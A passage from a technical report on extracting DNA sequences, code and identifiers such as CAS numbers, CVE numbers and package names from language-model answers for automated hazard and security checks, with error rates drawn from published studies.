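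The second automaton keeps a status that records the claim being made about a sequence. Words such as "primer", "targeting" and "silencing" set the status to targeting, and words such as "scrambled" and "non-targeting" set it to non-targeting. Each sequence normally receives the current status when the program reaches it.

The third automaton looks for the word "respectively", which changes how the claims and sequences pair up. Take this invented sentence:

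> The targeting and scrambled strands were ATGGCTTGCAAAGGTTAA and GATTACAGATTACAGATT, respectively.

The last status word before the first sequence is "scrambled", so both strands would otherwise count as non-targeting. Because the sentence says "respectively", the program matches the sequences to the status words in order.

The program then searches for each sequence in a database of human DNA and gene transcripts with blastn, a standard tool. A sequence counts as targeting if, for example, at least 17 consecutive letters match exactly. If the result contradicts the claim, the program raises an alert for a person to check.

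### What Seek & Blastn got wrong

Labbé's team developed the program on 48 papers they already knew well, 38 of which contained wrongly described sequences. They then ran it on 155 new papers and checked both sets by hand. The program extracted the right sequence with the right status in 304 of 342 cases (88.9%) on the development papers and 1,066 of 1,522 (70.0%) on the new ones.

| Error | Development papers (342 sequences) | New papers (1,522 sequences) |
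|---|---|---|
| Sequence missed | 11 (3.2%) | 146 (9.6%) |
| Sequence copied wrongly | 10 (2.9%) | 73 (4.8%) |
| – split into pieces | 6 | 28 |
| – letters lost | 4 | 12 |
| – letters added | 0 | 41 |
| Status not detected | 21 (6.1%) | 224 (14.7%) |
| Wrong status assigned | 1 (0.3%) | 14 (0.9%) |
| Wrong gene assigned | 22 (6.4%) | 83 (5.5%) |
| No gene detected for a targeting sequence | 65 of 294 (22.1%) | 782 of 1,452 (53.9%) |

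Some sequences had more than one error. The drop from 88.9% to 70.0% suggests that extraction rules developed on one set of documents may work much less well on others. The development papers closely resembled each other, while the new ones came from 90 journals and described a wider range of experiments. The new papers were still not a random sample, because the researchers found them by their similarity to the first set and by searching for sequences already known to be wrong.

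The accuracy of the database check fell much less. When the program had extracted the sequence and status correctly, its verdict was right for 96.4% of sequences in the first set and 92.7% in the second. Most of the loss in accuracy on new material therefore came from extraction, before the search.

The table also shows that binding was harder than copying. The program copied about 86% of the sequences in the new papers exactly, but it got both the sequence and its status right for only 70%, and it found no gene for more than half of the targeting sequences. A short rule can match a string of DNA letters, but finding the gene requires recognising names that authors write in many ways. Some official gene symbols, such as "WAS", are also English words. According to the *Seek & Blastn Standard Operating Procedure*, the tool assigns the status from the sentence that contains the sequence. A language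 model's answer often explains a sequence in one paragraph and prints it in a separate block below, where a sentence-based rule would find no claim. A current language model would probably do better at binding than a 2019 word list, but it would need to be tested separately.

The two kinds of error also affected the final result differently. Labbé and colleagues counted alerts by paper, and 38 of the 39 development papers that the program flagged did contain a wrong sequence. For the new papers, they report the same measure as 31 of 79 (39.2%). That denominator seems to include eight papers that the program failed to flag, because Labbé and colleagues list only 40 false alerts. Without those eight papers, the figure would be 31 of 71, or 44%.

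Binding errors caused many of the 40 false alerts. The program had extracted the wrong gene in 14 of those papers and assigned the wrong status in 11, but it had copied a sequence wrongly in only two. Of the eight misses, however, four came from wrongly copied sequences and three from overlooked sequences. In a hazard check, too, binding errors could well cause mostly false alarms and copying errors mostly misses.

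### Seek & Blastn on thousands of papers

Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, ran the program on more than 11,700 articles and checked the flagged ones by hand. They confirmed 1,535 wrongly identified sequences in 712 articles. The share of flagged articles that turned out to have a real error depended heavily on the source:

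| Articles screened | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that switch off one of 17 chosen genes | 144 | 75 (52%) |
| The journal *Oncology Reports* | 1,709 | 436 (26%) |
| The journal *Gene* | 742 | 128 (17%) |

The first group resembled papers the researchers already knew were faulty, so real errors were common there. Where errors are rarer, false alerts make up a larger share of all alerts, even if the program works equally well. An evaluation team should expect the same if it develops an extractor on answers full of hazardous content and then runs it on mostly harmless ones.

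Two-thirds of the confirmed errors (1,030 of 1,535) were sequences that targeted a gene or stretch of DNA other than the one named in the article. The program cannot flag these because it compares only targeting with non-targeting, so a person has to connect the sequence to the gene and compare the two. Of the 1,301 wrong PCR primers (sequences that mark the stretch of DNA to copy), 276 matched the corresponding gene of another species, typically rat or mouse. A record that links a sequence to a gene but omits the species would not show this difference.

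Park and colleagues note that they probably missed some errors, because they did not check by hand the articles that the program passed. They also note that some of the sequences they confirmed as wrong may be right, because blastn occasionally fails to find a real match.

In a later study of the journal *Molecular Cancer*, *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024) could not use the program because most papers kept their sequences in supplementary files. They copied the sequences by hand and typed out those that appeared only in figures. The papers had wrongly identified 251 (3.8%) of the 6,647 sequences. If a model puts its sequences in an attached file or a figure, an extractor that reads only the text of the answer would report none.

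Pathmendra and colleagues also handled uncertainty in a way worth copying. Some sequences supposedly targeted circular RNAs, for which databases are incomplete. If the researchers could not identify the claimed target, they classed the sequence as "non-verifiable", which is equivalent to unresolved, and counted it separately from the wrong ones.

### What screening software expects

Unlike Seek & Blastn, biosecurity screening programs check whether a sequence resembles one from a dangerous organism or toxin. They take the same kind of clean string as input, usually in a FASTA file. The Common Mechanism, a free program from the international biosecurity organisation IBBIS, reads that format.

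These programs serve companies that make DNA to order. A customer submits the sequence through an order form, so the company receives it separately from any prose. The US government's 2024 screening framework, which a May 2025 executive order sent back for revision, is also written for DNA providers and makers of synthesis machines. A screening program that performs well on NIST's test sequences can therefore still receive a damaged string when somebody connects it to a language model's answers.

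Under Seek & Blastn's published thresholds, such damage can cause either a reported extraction failure or a false alert. Suppose the 18-letter tag is part of a human gene, and a paper correctly describes it as targeting that gene. If the tag is copied in full, all 18 letters match consecutively and it passes. If the extractor splits it into two pieces of nine, the program reports that it did not extract the sequence correctly, because it expects at least 14 letters. This report is useful because the user can go back to the paper. If the extractor drops the ninth letter, the remaining 17 match only in stretches of eight and nine, so the program finds no clear target and raises a false alert about a correct paper.

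In biosecurity screening, a failed match would read as a clean result instead. The extractor therefore has to catch the damage before the search, and it can do so by storing a few facts with each string:

```
text in answer:   5'-ATG GCT TGC AAA GGT TAA-3'
string sent:      ATGGCTTGCAAAGGTTAA
type:             DNA (from "tag", "5'")
length:           18; the answer states 18
changes:          marks removed, 5 gaps closed
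bound to:         label on the tube
```

If the two lengths disagree, a person should review the item. The list of changes lets a reviewer repeat the cleaning, and the original text lets the extractor be rerun if someone later finds a fault in its rules. A FASTA header can include an item number that links to this record, so the tool's result can be matched to the right sentence.

### How exactly language models copy sequences

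Once a short script has found a DNA string, it can copy the string perfectly. A language model has to regenerate the string piece by piece and may change it. Published tests of this have used artificial strings and ordinary documents, not DNA, but they show where copying errors are likely.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings from the 26-letter alphabet almost flawlessly, but on strings with long runs of one letter they sometimes stopped early, kept going too long or returned nothing. Qwen3.5, asked to copy 300 b's, produced 79,984 characters. It also gave 69 empty answers on strings of one repeated letter and 43 on strings with moderate repetition, but none on random strings.

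Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 units made from only two symbols. All five failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%. In a separate test, the researchers built 1,000-letter strings by repeating a short block and changing some letters at random. The models copied these strings correctly less often when more of the repetition was left intact.

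Wen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to copy. A model can keep track of its position and retrieve the letter at that position in the original. Or it can look at the last few letters it wrote, find the same letters in the original and write whatever comes next. The second method fails if those letters occur in several places. Small models that the researchers trained and examined used a mixture of the two.

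By this reasoning, DNA should be harder to copy than random text but easier than a two-symbol string. In a random string of 1,000 letters, a given run of four letters would appear about 62 times with a two-letter alphabet and four times with DNA's four letters. With 26 letters, it would hardly ever appear twice. A model that matches longer runs could still copy random DNA without trouble. But many natural sequences contain short repeated units, and messenger RNA usually ends in a long run of A's, which is close to the worst case in both studies.

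Guo and colleagues also prove that some simplified models cannot stop correctly after a long run of identical letters. These models store numbers with limited precision, so beyond a certain length, one more letter no longer changes their prediction of what comes next. A model that has correctly written the last letter will therefore write another. The proof does not cover the designs of most leading models, although their failures look similar.

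These tests may overstate the problem for a careful user. Both teams chose difficult strings, Wen's team kept reasoning low or off wherever they report a setting, and developers have since released stronger models. But *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports frequent errors on more ordinary material too, when small open models were asked to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The models either replaced part of the text with a plausible alternative or continued past the end of the passage. Both errors would be hard to see in DNA, where every letter looks plausible.

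To reduce copying errors, Zhang's team built a program that detects when the model has started to copy, proposes the next stretch of the source text and accepts it up to the first doubtful point. This raised the share of exact copies by about 35% relative to the unaided models. An extractor can go further by having the model mark only where the sequence begins and ends. Ordinary code can then copy the text between those points, so the model never has to write the sequence.

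If a model has written out the sequence, code can clean the copy and the answer in the same way, then search for the copy in the answer. A changed letter will usually make the search fail, but a shortened copy will pass because `ATGGCTTGCAAAGG` occurs in the answer as the first 14 letters of the tag. The script should therefore also check the characters on either side of the match. If the character after the match is another DNA letter, the copy probably ended too soon.

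## How is code separated from prose and reassembled for security analysis?

A code analyser reads files, so the extractor must identify which lines of an answer are code, which file each line belongs to and what order the pieces go in. A program can be spread over several parts of an answer, with explanations and corrections in between, and putting the parts in a different order can produce a different program.

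### Finding the code

Most chat models format answers in Markdown, which puts a code block between two lines of three backticks, called fences. The opening fence can include a language label such as `python`. If the model follows this convention, a short script can extract the code exactly.

Fences fail in several ways. Without a closing fence, the rest of the answer looks like code, and without any fences, the code looks like prose. A script that itself writes a Markdown file may contain a fence, which ends the block too early. One block can also hold two languages, such as a web page with JavaScript inside it, or a terminal session that mixes commands with their output:

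```
$ python total.py
2
```

Only the text after the `$` is a command. The 2 is the program's output, so an extractor that saved both lines as a shell script would wrongly include that output as a command.

Some models return code inside JSON, a data format that writes each line break as `\n`. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models sometimes escape these line breaks twice, which makes nearly every program fail its tests unless the extractor corrects it. The study's extractor also records which method it used on each answer, so readers can later separate formatting failures from faulty code.

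A line classifier scores each line by how much it looks like code, so it doesn't depend on fences. In the classifier from *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026), a line gains points for operators, programming keywords, indentation and brackets that directly follow a word. It loses points for bullets and numbering, and 20 points for a typical opening of an explanation. Classifiers can also learn such rules from examples. *Identifying non-natural language artifacts in bug reports* (2021) describes one that uses eleven features of each line and the line's three-character sequences. Line classifiers can miss code that contains English, because a line in the middle of a long comment may have no punctuation that marks it as code.

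Island parsing searches text for whole code constructs, such as functions or assignments (the "islands"), and skips everything else (the "water"). *Extracting Structural Information from Bug Reports*, by Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues, describes infoZilla, a 2008 tool that uses island parsing on bug reports about the programming environment Eclipse. infoZilla first removes patches and crash reports, whose formats are easy to recognise. It then searches the remaining text for Java constructs and extends each one outwards until it finds no more code. It treats statements that could be mistaken for English as code only if they are on their own line.

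The researchers checked 200 reports, half of which infoZilla had marked as containing code, and found about three mistakes, an accuracy of 98.5%. This test covered only whether a report contained code, so a report would have counted as correct even if infoZilla had extracted only half its code. The published recall of 98.9% is probably too high. infoZilla found 19,229 pieces of code in 161,500 reports, so the unmarked reports outnumbered the marked ones by at least seven to one. If it missed code in 1% of the unmarked reports, as the sample suggests, recall would be 93% or lower.

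*Extracting Structured Data from Natural Language Documents with Island Parsing* (Bacchelli, Cleve and colleagues, 2011) describes a full grammar for the islands. The grammar accepts incomplete code, such as the first line of a Java method without its body. It also has to reject English that could be read as code. For example, "by method getTotal()" contains what could legally be the start of a Java method with the return type `method`. The grammar rejects this reading because Java programmers capitalise the names of such types. On 183 emails from three software projects, precision was 99% and recall 94% to 97%. Most of the misses were due to untidy email text, which in a few cases cut off a name in the middle. The parser stores the type and exact position of every fragment, which would let a reviewer find it in the answer.

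Later work kept the idea but changed the parser. *Mining structured data in natural language artifacts with island parsing* (Bacchelli, Mocci and colleagues, 2017) extended the method, and *Learning Lenient Parsing & Typing via Indirect Supervision* (2019) trained neural networks to parse incomplete fragments. Python is harder than Java for island parsing because it uses less punctuation. For example, a line containing only the word `Done` is a valid Python expression.

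### How benchmarks clean model outputs

Coding benchmarks have the same extraction problem because they must run the code a model writes. HumanEval, a common one, has 164 Python problems, and a model passes a problem if its function passes the tests. EvalPlus extends HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. According to its documentation, model outputs can contain lines of ordinary language or unfinished extra code, and EvalPlus includes a tool called `sanitize` to remove them.

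An adaptation of that tool by didi (2024) works in three steps:

1. It tries every run of two or more consecutive lines and keeps the run with the most non-blank lines that parses as Python.
2. It builds a syntax tree of that run and keeps only imports, classes, top-level assignments and functions that contain a `return` statement. If the code defines the same name twice, the first definition stays.
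3. If the user names a main function, the tool also drops every definition that this function does not use.

This works well for a benchmark that tests one function by calling it, but badly for a security check. Code usually deletes or sends a file in a top-level call or in a function that returns nothing, and step 2 removes both. In the three-line script from the first section, which adds up two weights, the tool would keep both assignments and remove the top-level call `print(total)`.

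Cleaning can also hide errors. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) notes that after cleaning, the compile-error rate describes the code the cleaner kept rather than what the model wrote. EvalPlus offers a second tool that lists the code that fails to parse before and after cleaning, and an evaluator should store both lists. The pipeline in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) records a syntax failure when code still does not parse, so the code stays in the results.

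### How much the cleaning rule changes the score

Kowalczuk and colleagues measured this directly. They asked eight small open models to translate programs from one language to another, then cleaned the same outputs with four different rules and ran the tests each time. These are the shares of translations that passed, for four of the models:

| Cleaning rule | Codestral | Dolphin-Mixtral | Llama 3 | Phi-3 |
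|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete the fences | 23.7% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| delete the fences and known opening phrases | 53.3% | 26.0% | 17.4% | 8.9% |
| assume the requested format and keep only the fenced code | 53.6% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| score each line and repair the fences | 56.3% | 27.5% | 17.9% | 9.8% |

Dolphin-Mixtral scores slightly higher than Codestral under the first rule, but Codestral scores twice as high as Dolphin-Mixtral under the last. Llama 3 scores zero under the third rule because the rule assumes that answers start with code, and many of Llama 3's start with a remark. The average pass rate across all eight models was 7.3 percentage points higher with line scoring than with the first rule.

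Other researchers have also found, by accident, that code fences can lower a model's score. In *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025), the model Dream 7B scored about 8% below its published HumanEval result because it sometimes put its code inside fences. Extracting the code first reduced the gap to less than 2%. The effect was much larger in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), where models had to repair faulty programs. The best model's pass rate averaged 70% on three of the four datasets but was at most 3% on the fourth, where it had added fences to its programs. The researchers' first fix missed some of these fences because it looked for them only at the start of a line.

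All of these models are small or experimental, and current leading models probably follow formatting instructions more reliably. A failed extraction in a coding benchmark lowers the model's score, which gives its developer a reason to investigate. In a hazard check, a failed extraction can instead make the answer look safe, as with SMILES strings that fail to parse.

### Putting the pieces back together

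Suppose a model gives this invented answer:

> Save this as `total.py`:
>
> ```
> weights = [1.5, 1.0]
> print(round(sum(weights)))
> ```
>
> Python rounds 2.5 down to 2. To round halves up, put this function above the script:
>
> ```
> def round(x):
>     return math.floor(x + 0.5)
> ```

An extractor that joins the blocks in the order they appear produces a file that runs and prints 2. The script calls Python's built-in `round` function because the new definition comes after the call.

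If the extractor follows the text and puts the function first, the program stops with an error, because the answer never imports Python's `math` module. With that line added, the file is complete:

```
import math                       # added by the extractor

def round(x):                     # block 2, moved up
    return math.floor(x + 0.5)

weights = [1.5, 1.0]              # block 1
print(round(sum(weights)))
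```

This version prints 3, as intended. An extractor that ran the code in each order and kept the first one that worked would have chosen the wrong file.

Rules from published tools do worse on this answer. For example, a script in AReaL, inclusionAI's system for training language models, keeps only the last block that parses. If the function meets the script's minimum length, it would be the only code left.

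| Assembly rule | Result |
|---|---|
| both blocks, in the order printed | prints 2 |
| both blocks, function first | stops with an error |
| function first, import added | prints 3 |
| didi's version of `sanitize`, on the whole answer | keeps only `weights = [1.5, 1.0]` |
| last block that parses | keeps only the function |

If no block parses, the AReaL script returns nothing, and the line that would have logged a warning is switched off.

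The right order for the code blocks depends on the surrounding prose, so discarding the prose loses the instructions for assembling them. Phrases such as "replace the function with", "add this at the top" and "in a second file" show where a block belongs. If the prose doesn't make the order clear, the extractor can build and analyse each plausible version, as with an ambiguous chemical name. It should also keep the original answer, as the evaluation in *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) does, so that a reviewer can rebuild the file differently.

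Corrections need a similar decision. If a later block redefines a function, the extractor should normally put the new version where the old one was, because adding it at the end can leave earlier calls using the old version. The record should still include the old version, because a reader of the answer has both.

Patches list only the changes to a file, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each added one:

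```
-print(round(sum(weights)))
+print(sum(weights))
```

Python accepts these two lines as a program because a plus or minus sign in front of an expression is legal. An extractor that relied on the parser would therefore save a file containing both the old and the new line. If the answer includes the original file, the extractor can apply the patch to it. Otherwise it can remove the deleted lines and the plus signs before parsing, as Bacchelli and colleagues did, and mark the result as a fragment.

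Placeholders are easy to miss for a similar reason. Models often shorten a long file with three dots or a comment such as `# rest of the code unchanged`. Python ignores comments and treats three dots as a valid expression that does nothing, so `def load(path): ...` parses as a complete function with an empty body. If an earlier block contains the missing code, the extractor can restore it. Otherwise, it should record the gap as unresolved.

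Missing imports are often easy to infer. In the example, `math.floor` almost certainly refers to the standard `math` module. The extractor still has to add the import line, so that line needs the same "inferred" label as a solvent that the answer did not name. Whether an imported package exists is a separate question.

### How often extracted code compiles

Many analysers need code that compiles, but a large share of model-written code does not. After the best of the four cleaning rules, 14% of Codestral's translations failed to compile, as did 76% of those from the weakest model that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested. Codestral's failure rate varied widely by target language, from under 4% for Java to 19% for Rust and 34% for Go. Go's compiler rejects unused imports and variables, so cutting a correct program short can make it fail to compile.

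Almost all of Codestral's Python passed this stage, but 32% of it crashed when run. Passing a Python syntax check is therefore weak evidence that a script works. All the tasks were complete, self-contained programs, so fragments from ordinary answers would presumably compile less often.

### What analysers do with incomplete code

CodeQL, GitHub's security analyser, converts source code into a database and searches it for patterns that indicate flaws. Its need for a build depends on the language, according to GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning for compiled languages* and GitHub's *CodeQL build options and steps for compiled languages*:

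| Language | What CodeQL needs | Consequence for a fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Python, JavaScript and other interpreted languages | source files | no build to fail |
| C, C++, C#, Java | source files, and ideally their dependencies | missing dependencies can make results less accurate |
| Rust | source files and a project file | the extractor has to supply the project file |
| Go, Kotlin, Swift | a build | code that the build leaves out goes unanalysed |

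When CodeQL builds the code, it scans only the files that the build includes. If it finds no source code, it stops with an error. If only some files fail, GitHub's *Extraction errors in the database* states that CodeQL writes the errors to a log file, and calls a small number of them healthy. That is reasonable for a project with thousands of files, but if an answer contains three files and one fails, a third of them are missing. GitHub's *CodeQL scanned fewer lines than expected* describes how to check for missing files in either case: the user can compare the input files with `src.zip`, where CodeQL keeps a copy of the source files it scanned.

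The analysis also depends on how the extractor assembles the code. If it saves the original and corrected versions of a Java class as two files, the class names collide. GitHub warns that CodeQL may then fail to connect a call to the method it refers to.

Semgrep, another widely used analyser, compares source code with a set of patterns and normally needs no build. Its defaults suit a programmer who wants a quick scan of a large project. According to Semgrep's command reference, it skips files that have unknown extensions or are larger than 1 MB. It gives each rule five seconds per file and skips the file after three rules have timed out. It lists the files that failed to parse only if the user asks for detailed output. If an extractor saves a Python script as `block1.txt`, Semgrep could therefore report no findings because it ran no Python rules on the script.

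The exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, does not resolve this, because a Semgrep scan returns 0 by default with or without findings. The `--strict` option makes it return a nonzero code for warning-level problems. According to Semgrep's contributor guide, a parse time of −1 in the timing data indicates a parsing error.

In a log in GitLab's *Semgrep analyzer fails with some C files*, Semgrep reported that it had only partially analysed one file because of a parsing or internal error. The next line reads "Ran 304 rules on 3 files: 5 findings." A grader that stored only that last line would record three analysed files. PHPStan, an analyser for PHP, is stricter. PHPStan's *Error Identifier* explains that a file it cannot parse always causes an error, which the user cannot switch off.

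For each file, the extractor should record whether the analyser read all of it, part of it or none. The security company Trail of Bits similarly requires the report in its Semgrep procedure to list every scan that failed or did not run.

Static analysis can still run the model's code, because a build can execute scripts that come with the project. CodeQL compiles and runs Rust build scripts even in its mode without a full build. An evaluation team should therefore run the analyser on an isolated machine, as EvalPlus recommends for running ordinary benchmark answers. A machine without internet access may be unable to download missing dependencies, which can make CodeQL's results less accurate.

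### What a fragment can show about harm

An analyser can show that a fragment contains a particular operation, such as deleting a file, opening a network connection or calling a function with a known weakness. It can often trace a value from one line to another within the fragment. Such findings are useful because a reviewer can check each one against the line that caused it.

Much of what determines harm lies outside the fragment. Take this harmless clean-up script:

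```
for path in old_files:
    os.remove(path)
```

The analyser can report that the code deletes files, but whether it clears a temporary folder or somebody's documents depends on `old_files`, which another block, a configuration file or the user may define. According to Trail of Bits, the free version of Semgrep cannot follow data from one file to another. If the extractor saves the two blocks as separate files, Semgrep therefore cannot connect the deletion to the definition of `old_files`, even when the answer includes it.

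A finding may also indicate something other than what the evaluation is meant to measure. Many of the rules in CodeQL and Semgrep look for mistakes that would let an attacker misuse a program, so a clumsy but harmless web form can produce several findings while a carefully written harmful program may produce none. Rules that look for malicious behaviour suit the evaluation better, but they still depend on inferring intent from operations that ordinary software also performs.

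Static analysis also cannot establish that the code works, because that depends on the system it runs on, the software versions installed there and the values that replace the placeholders. Running the code in isolation would partly test whether it works, but only for the version that the extractor assembled. In the rounding example, running the blocks in printed order would have confirmed that the program works and prints 2.

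## What happens when an answer cites identifiers that do not exist?

An answer may refer to a chemical, a protein, a software flaw or a package by its identifier. These are the easiest items to extract, because a tool can often accept them without any conversion. But language models frequently write wrong ones. A wrong identifier has one of three faults, and each needs its own test:

| In the answer | Fault | Test that catches it |
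|---|---|---|
| aspirin, CAS 50-78-3 | malformed: the number breaks the rules of its format | a calculation on the digits |
| aspirin, CAS 9999999-99-5 | unassigned: the number follows the rules, but no substance has it | a lookup in the registry |
| aspirin, CAS 64-17-5 | mismatched: the number is real but belongs to ethanol | a comparison of the record with the claim |

If an answer gives ethanol's number for aspirin, a program that checks only whether the number exists will accept it. The program will then send ethanol to the control-list matcher and report a result for a compound the answer never named. To catch this, the extractor has to store the word "aspirin" with the number so that a later step can compare the two.

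### What the CAS check digit catches

A CAS number has up to ten digits in three groups, according to CAS, the organisation that assigns them. The first group has two to seven digits, the second has two, and the third is a single check digit, which depends on all the others. To test a number, a program multiplies the digits before the check digit by 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the right, and adds up the results. For aspirin, 50-78-2:

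```
8×1 + 7×2 + 0×3 + 5×4 = 42
```

The total ends in 2, which matches the check digit. Only one of the ten possible check digits is right for any set of leading digits, so a number that a model makes up without doing this sum has about a one in ten chance of passing. The share of wrong numbers that pass may be higher, because a model may recall a genuine number that belongs to another substance, and genuine numbers always pass.

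The check digit is better at catching typing errors. Of the 45 ways to change one digit of aspirin's number, 43 fail the test. One of the other two, 00-78-2, is not allowed because CAS numbers don't start with a zero. The other, 50-28-2, is the number of the hormone estradiol. It passes because the 7 counts double, so replacing it with a 2 lowers the total by ten.

A failed test doesn't show what the right number is. The number 50-78-3 fails, but three numbers that differ from it by one digit pass: 50-78-2, 50-79-3 and 57-78-3. Correcting the number automatically would therefore carry the same risk as repairing an invalid SMILES string.

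The test can also accept text that was never a CAS number. For example, "2024-12-6", one way to write 6 December 2024, has the right format and check digit. *EPA's DSSTox database*, an account of the US environmental agency's chemical database, treats a number that passes both the format and check-digit tests as only potentially valid until CAS's own records confirm it.

Free databases are weaker evidence. *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021* warns that the CAS numbers on many free sites don't come directly from CAS and can have significant quality problems. It adds that one substance occasionally has two numbers, for example because CAS first registered it under a trade name without knowing its full structure. According to *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences*, published numbers may also be out of date or deleted. A number missing from a free database should therefore count as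 unresolved, and an apparent mismatch may come from an old number for the same substance.

### Identifiers without a check digit

Most other identifiers offer less protection:

| Identifier | Example | Can a calculation catch an invented one? | What to compare with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS number | `50-78-2` (aspirin) | about nine times in ten | name and structure |
| InChIKey | `BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N` (aspirin) | only if the answer also gives the structure | name and structure |
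| CVE number | `CVE-2014-0160` (Heartbleed) | no | product, versions and type of flaw |
| UniProt accession | `P01308` (human insulin) | no | protein, species and sequence |

A CVE number consists of a year and at least four more digits, so almost any invented one will pass a format check. An accession in UniProt, a protein database, has a fixed pattern of letters and digits but no check digit. The first useful test for both is a database lookup. A CVE number missing from public databases may still be reserved for a flaw whose details are not yet public.

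An InChIKey is a 27-character code that software computes from a molecule's InChI. Nobody has to register it, so a missing database record doesn't prove that a model invented the key. If the answer also contains the structure, a program can compute the key from it and compare the result with the cited key, without consulting a registry. Software can't compute the structure from the key, so a key on its own still needs a lookup.

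### How ChatGPT handled CVE numbers

In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT on CVE numbers between April and June 2024. They took 100 real numbers from GitHub's advisory database and used a script to invent 100 more, keeping only those missing from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

They first asked ChatGPT to write a security advisory for each number, including the affected product, the severity and a description. One evaluator judged the advisories plausible for 96 of the real numbers and 97 of the invented ones. The evaluator then compared the advisories for the 100 real numbers with the actual records. Of these, 95 were totally different from the record, and none was even "quite similar".

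Next, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of the invented numbers was real or fake. It did not flag any of them as fake.

Finally, they gave ChatGPT an advisory and asked for its number:

| Source of the advisory | Result |
|---|---|
| real records | right number for 94 of 100 |
| ChatGPT's own advisories for the real numbers | original number for 1 of 100 |
| ChatGPT's advisories for the invented numbers | a number that exists for 10 of 100 |

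The ten in the last row are mismatched identifiers. The flaws they supposedly describe are fictional, but an existence check would accept all ten.

The 94 in the first row is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which ChatGPT seemed to have almost no information about the same numbers. One possible explanation is that the records contain the CVE number and ChatGPT copied it. The paper doesn't mention removing the number.

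The results show that a judge can't infer from a detailed, believable description that a CVE number is right, although the model is now old and a newer one with web access could look the numbers up. Dates are not a reliable sign either. The evaluator treated an advisory as suspect if its publication year differed from the year in the number, but the paper's example of a real record, CVE-2016-3722, has a 2022 publication date.

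### Invented software packages

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made code that developers download by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the program will not run, or an attacker may register the name and fill the package with malware.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, tested 16 models that were current in early 2024 and found 205,474 different invented package names. About 45% of these names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt, so many of the errors were consistent rather than random. According to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the study covered 576,000 code samples, and the share of invented packages averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

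Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one nonexistent package. The open model, DeepSeek, was no worse than the commercial ones. The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest from 2024, but none of the models could search the registries, and developers have since released stronger models.

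The rate also depends on the programming language. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o invented at least one package in 1.8% of its answers for JavaScript, 3.5% for Python and 11.0% for Rust.

Churilov's corrections to earlier versions of the paper are a useful warning for anyone building a checker. Those versions compared names with package lists from 2025. When Churilov checked the live registries and applied stricter rules, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions dropped out:

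| Reason | Mentions |
|---|---|
| correct import of a package that has a different name | 189 |
| package existed but was missing from the old list | 51 |
| name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| status unknown, or a spelling variant | 12 |

The most common error arises because a package's name in a program can differ from its name in the registry. For example, Python code loads the package PyYAML with `import yaml`. An extractor should record whether a name came from an import or from an installation command such as `pip install`, which needs the exact registry name.

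The new check classifies each name as existing, absent or unknown. Churilov queried each registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four results showed it was absent. Time-outs and server errors counted as unknown, so a bad connection could not cause a real package to be counted as absent. The same rule would work for CAS and CVE numbers. A team with sensitive material could apply it to downloaded copies of the registries instead.

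### Chemical and biological identifiers

Models have more trouble with arbitrary numeric identifiers than with package names. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of terms in two standard vocabularies. Both models were right for about 9% of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, which lists signs and symptoms of disease, and for 17% to 18% of 4,023 terms for parts of cells in the Gene Ontology. Accuracy was below 1% for terms that nobody had used to describe a disease or a protein.

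The models seem to know an identifier only if they have seen it often. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation. After training on pairs of terms and identifiers, models could work out some unseen gene symbols, which resemble the names they stand for, but not the arbitrary numbers of HPO or the Gene Ontology. CAS numbers are just as arbitrary, so models probably do badly on those of obscure chemicals, although none of these studies tested CAS numbers.

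Wrong identifiers often belong to something else. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, three models described 27 images of patients in HPO terms and gave an identifier for each term. The researchers counted wrong identifiers and those that did not exist separately, so subtraction gives a minimum for the mismatched ones:

| Model | Identifiers | Wrong | Not in HPO | Wrong but real |
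|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 117 | 67 | 40 | at least 27 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 56 | 46 | 18 | at least 28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 63 | 62 | 26 | at least 36 |

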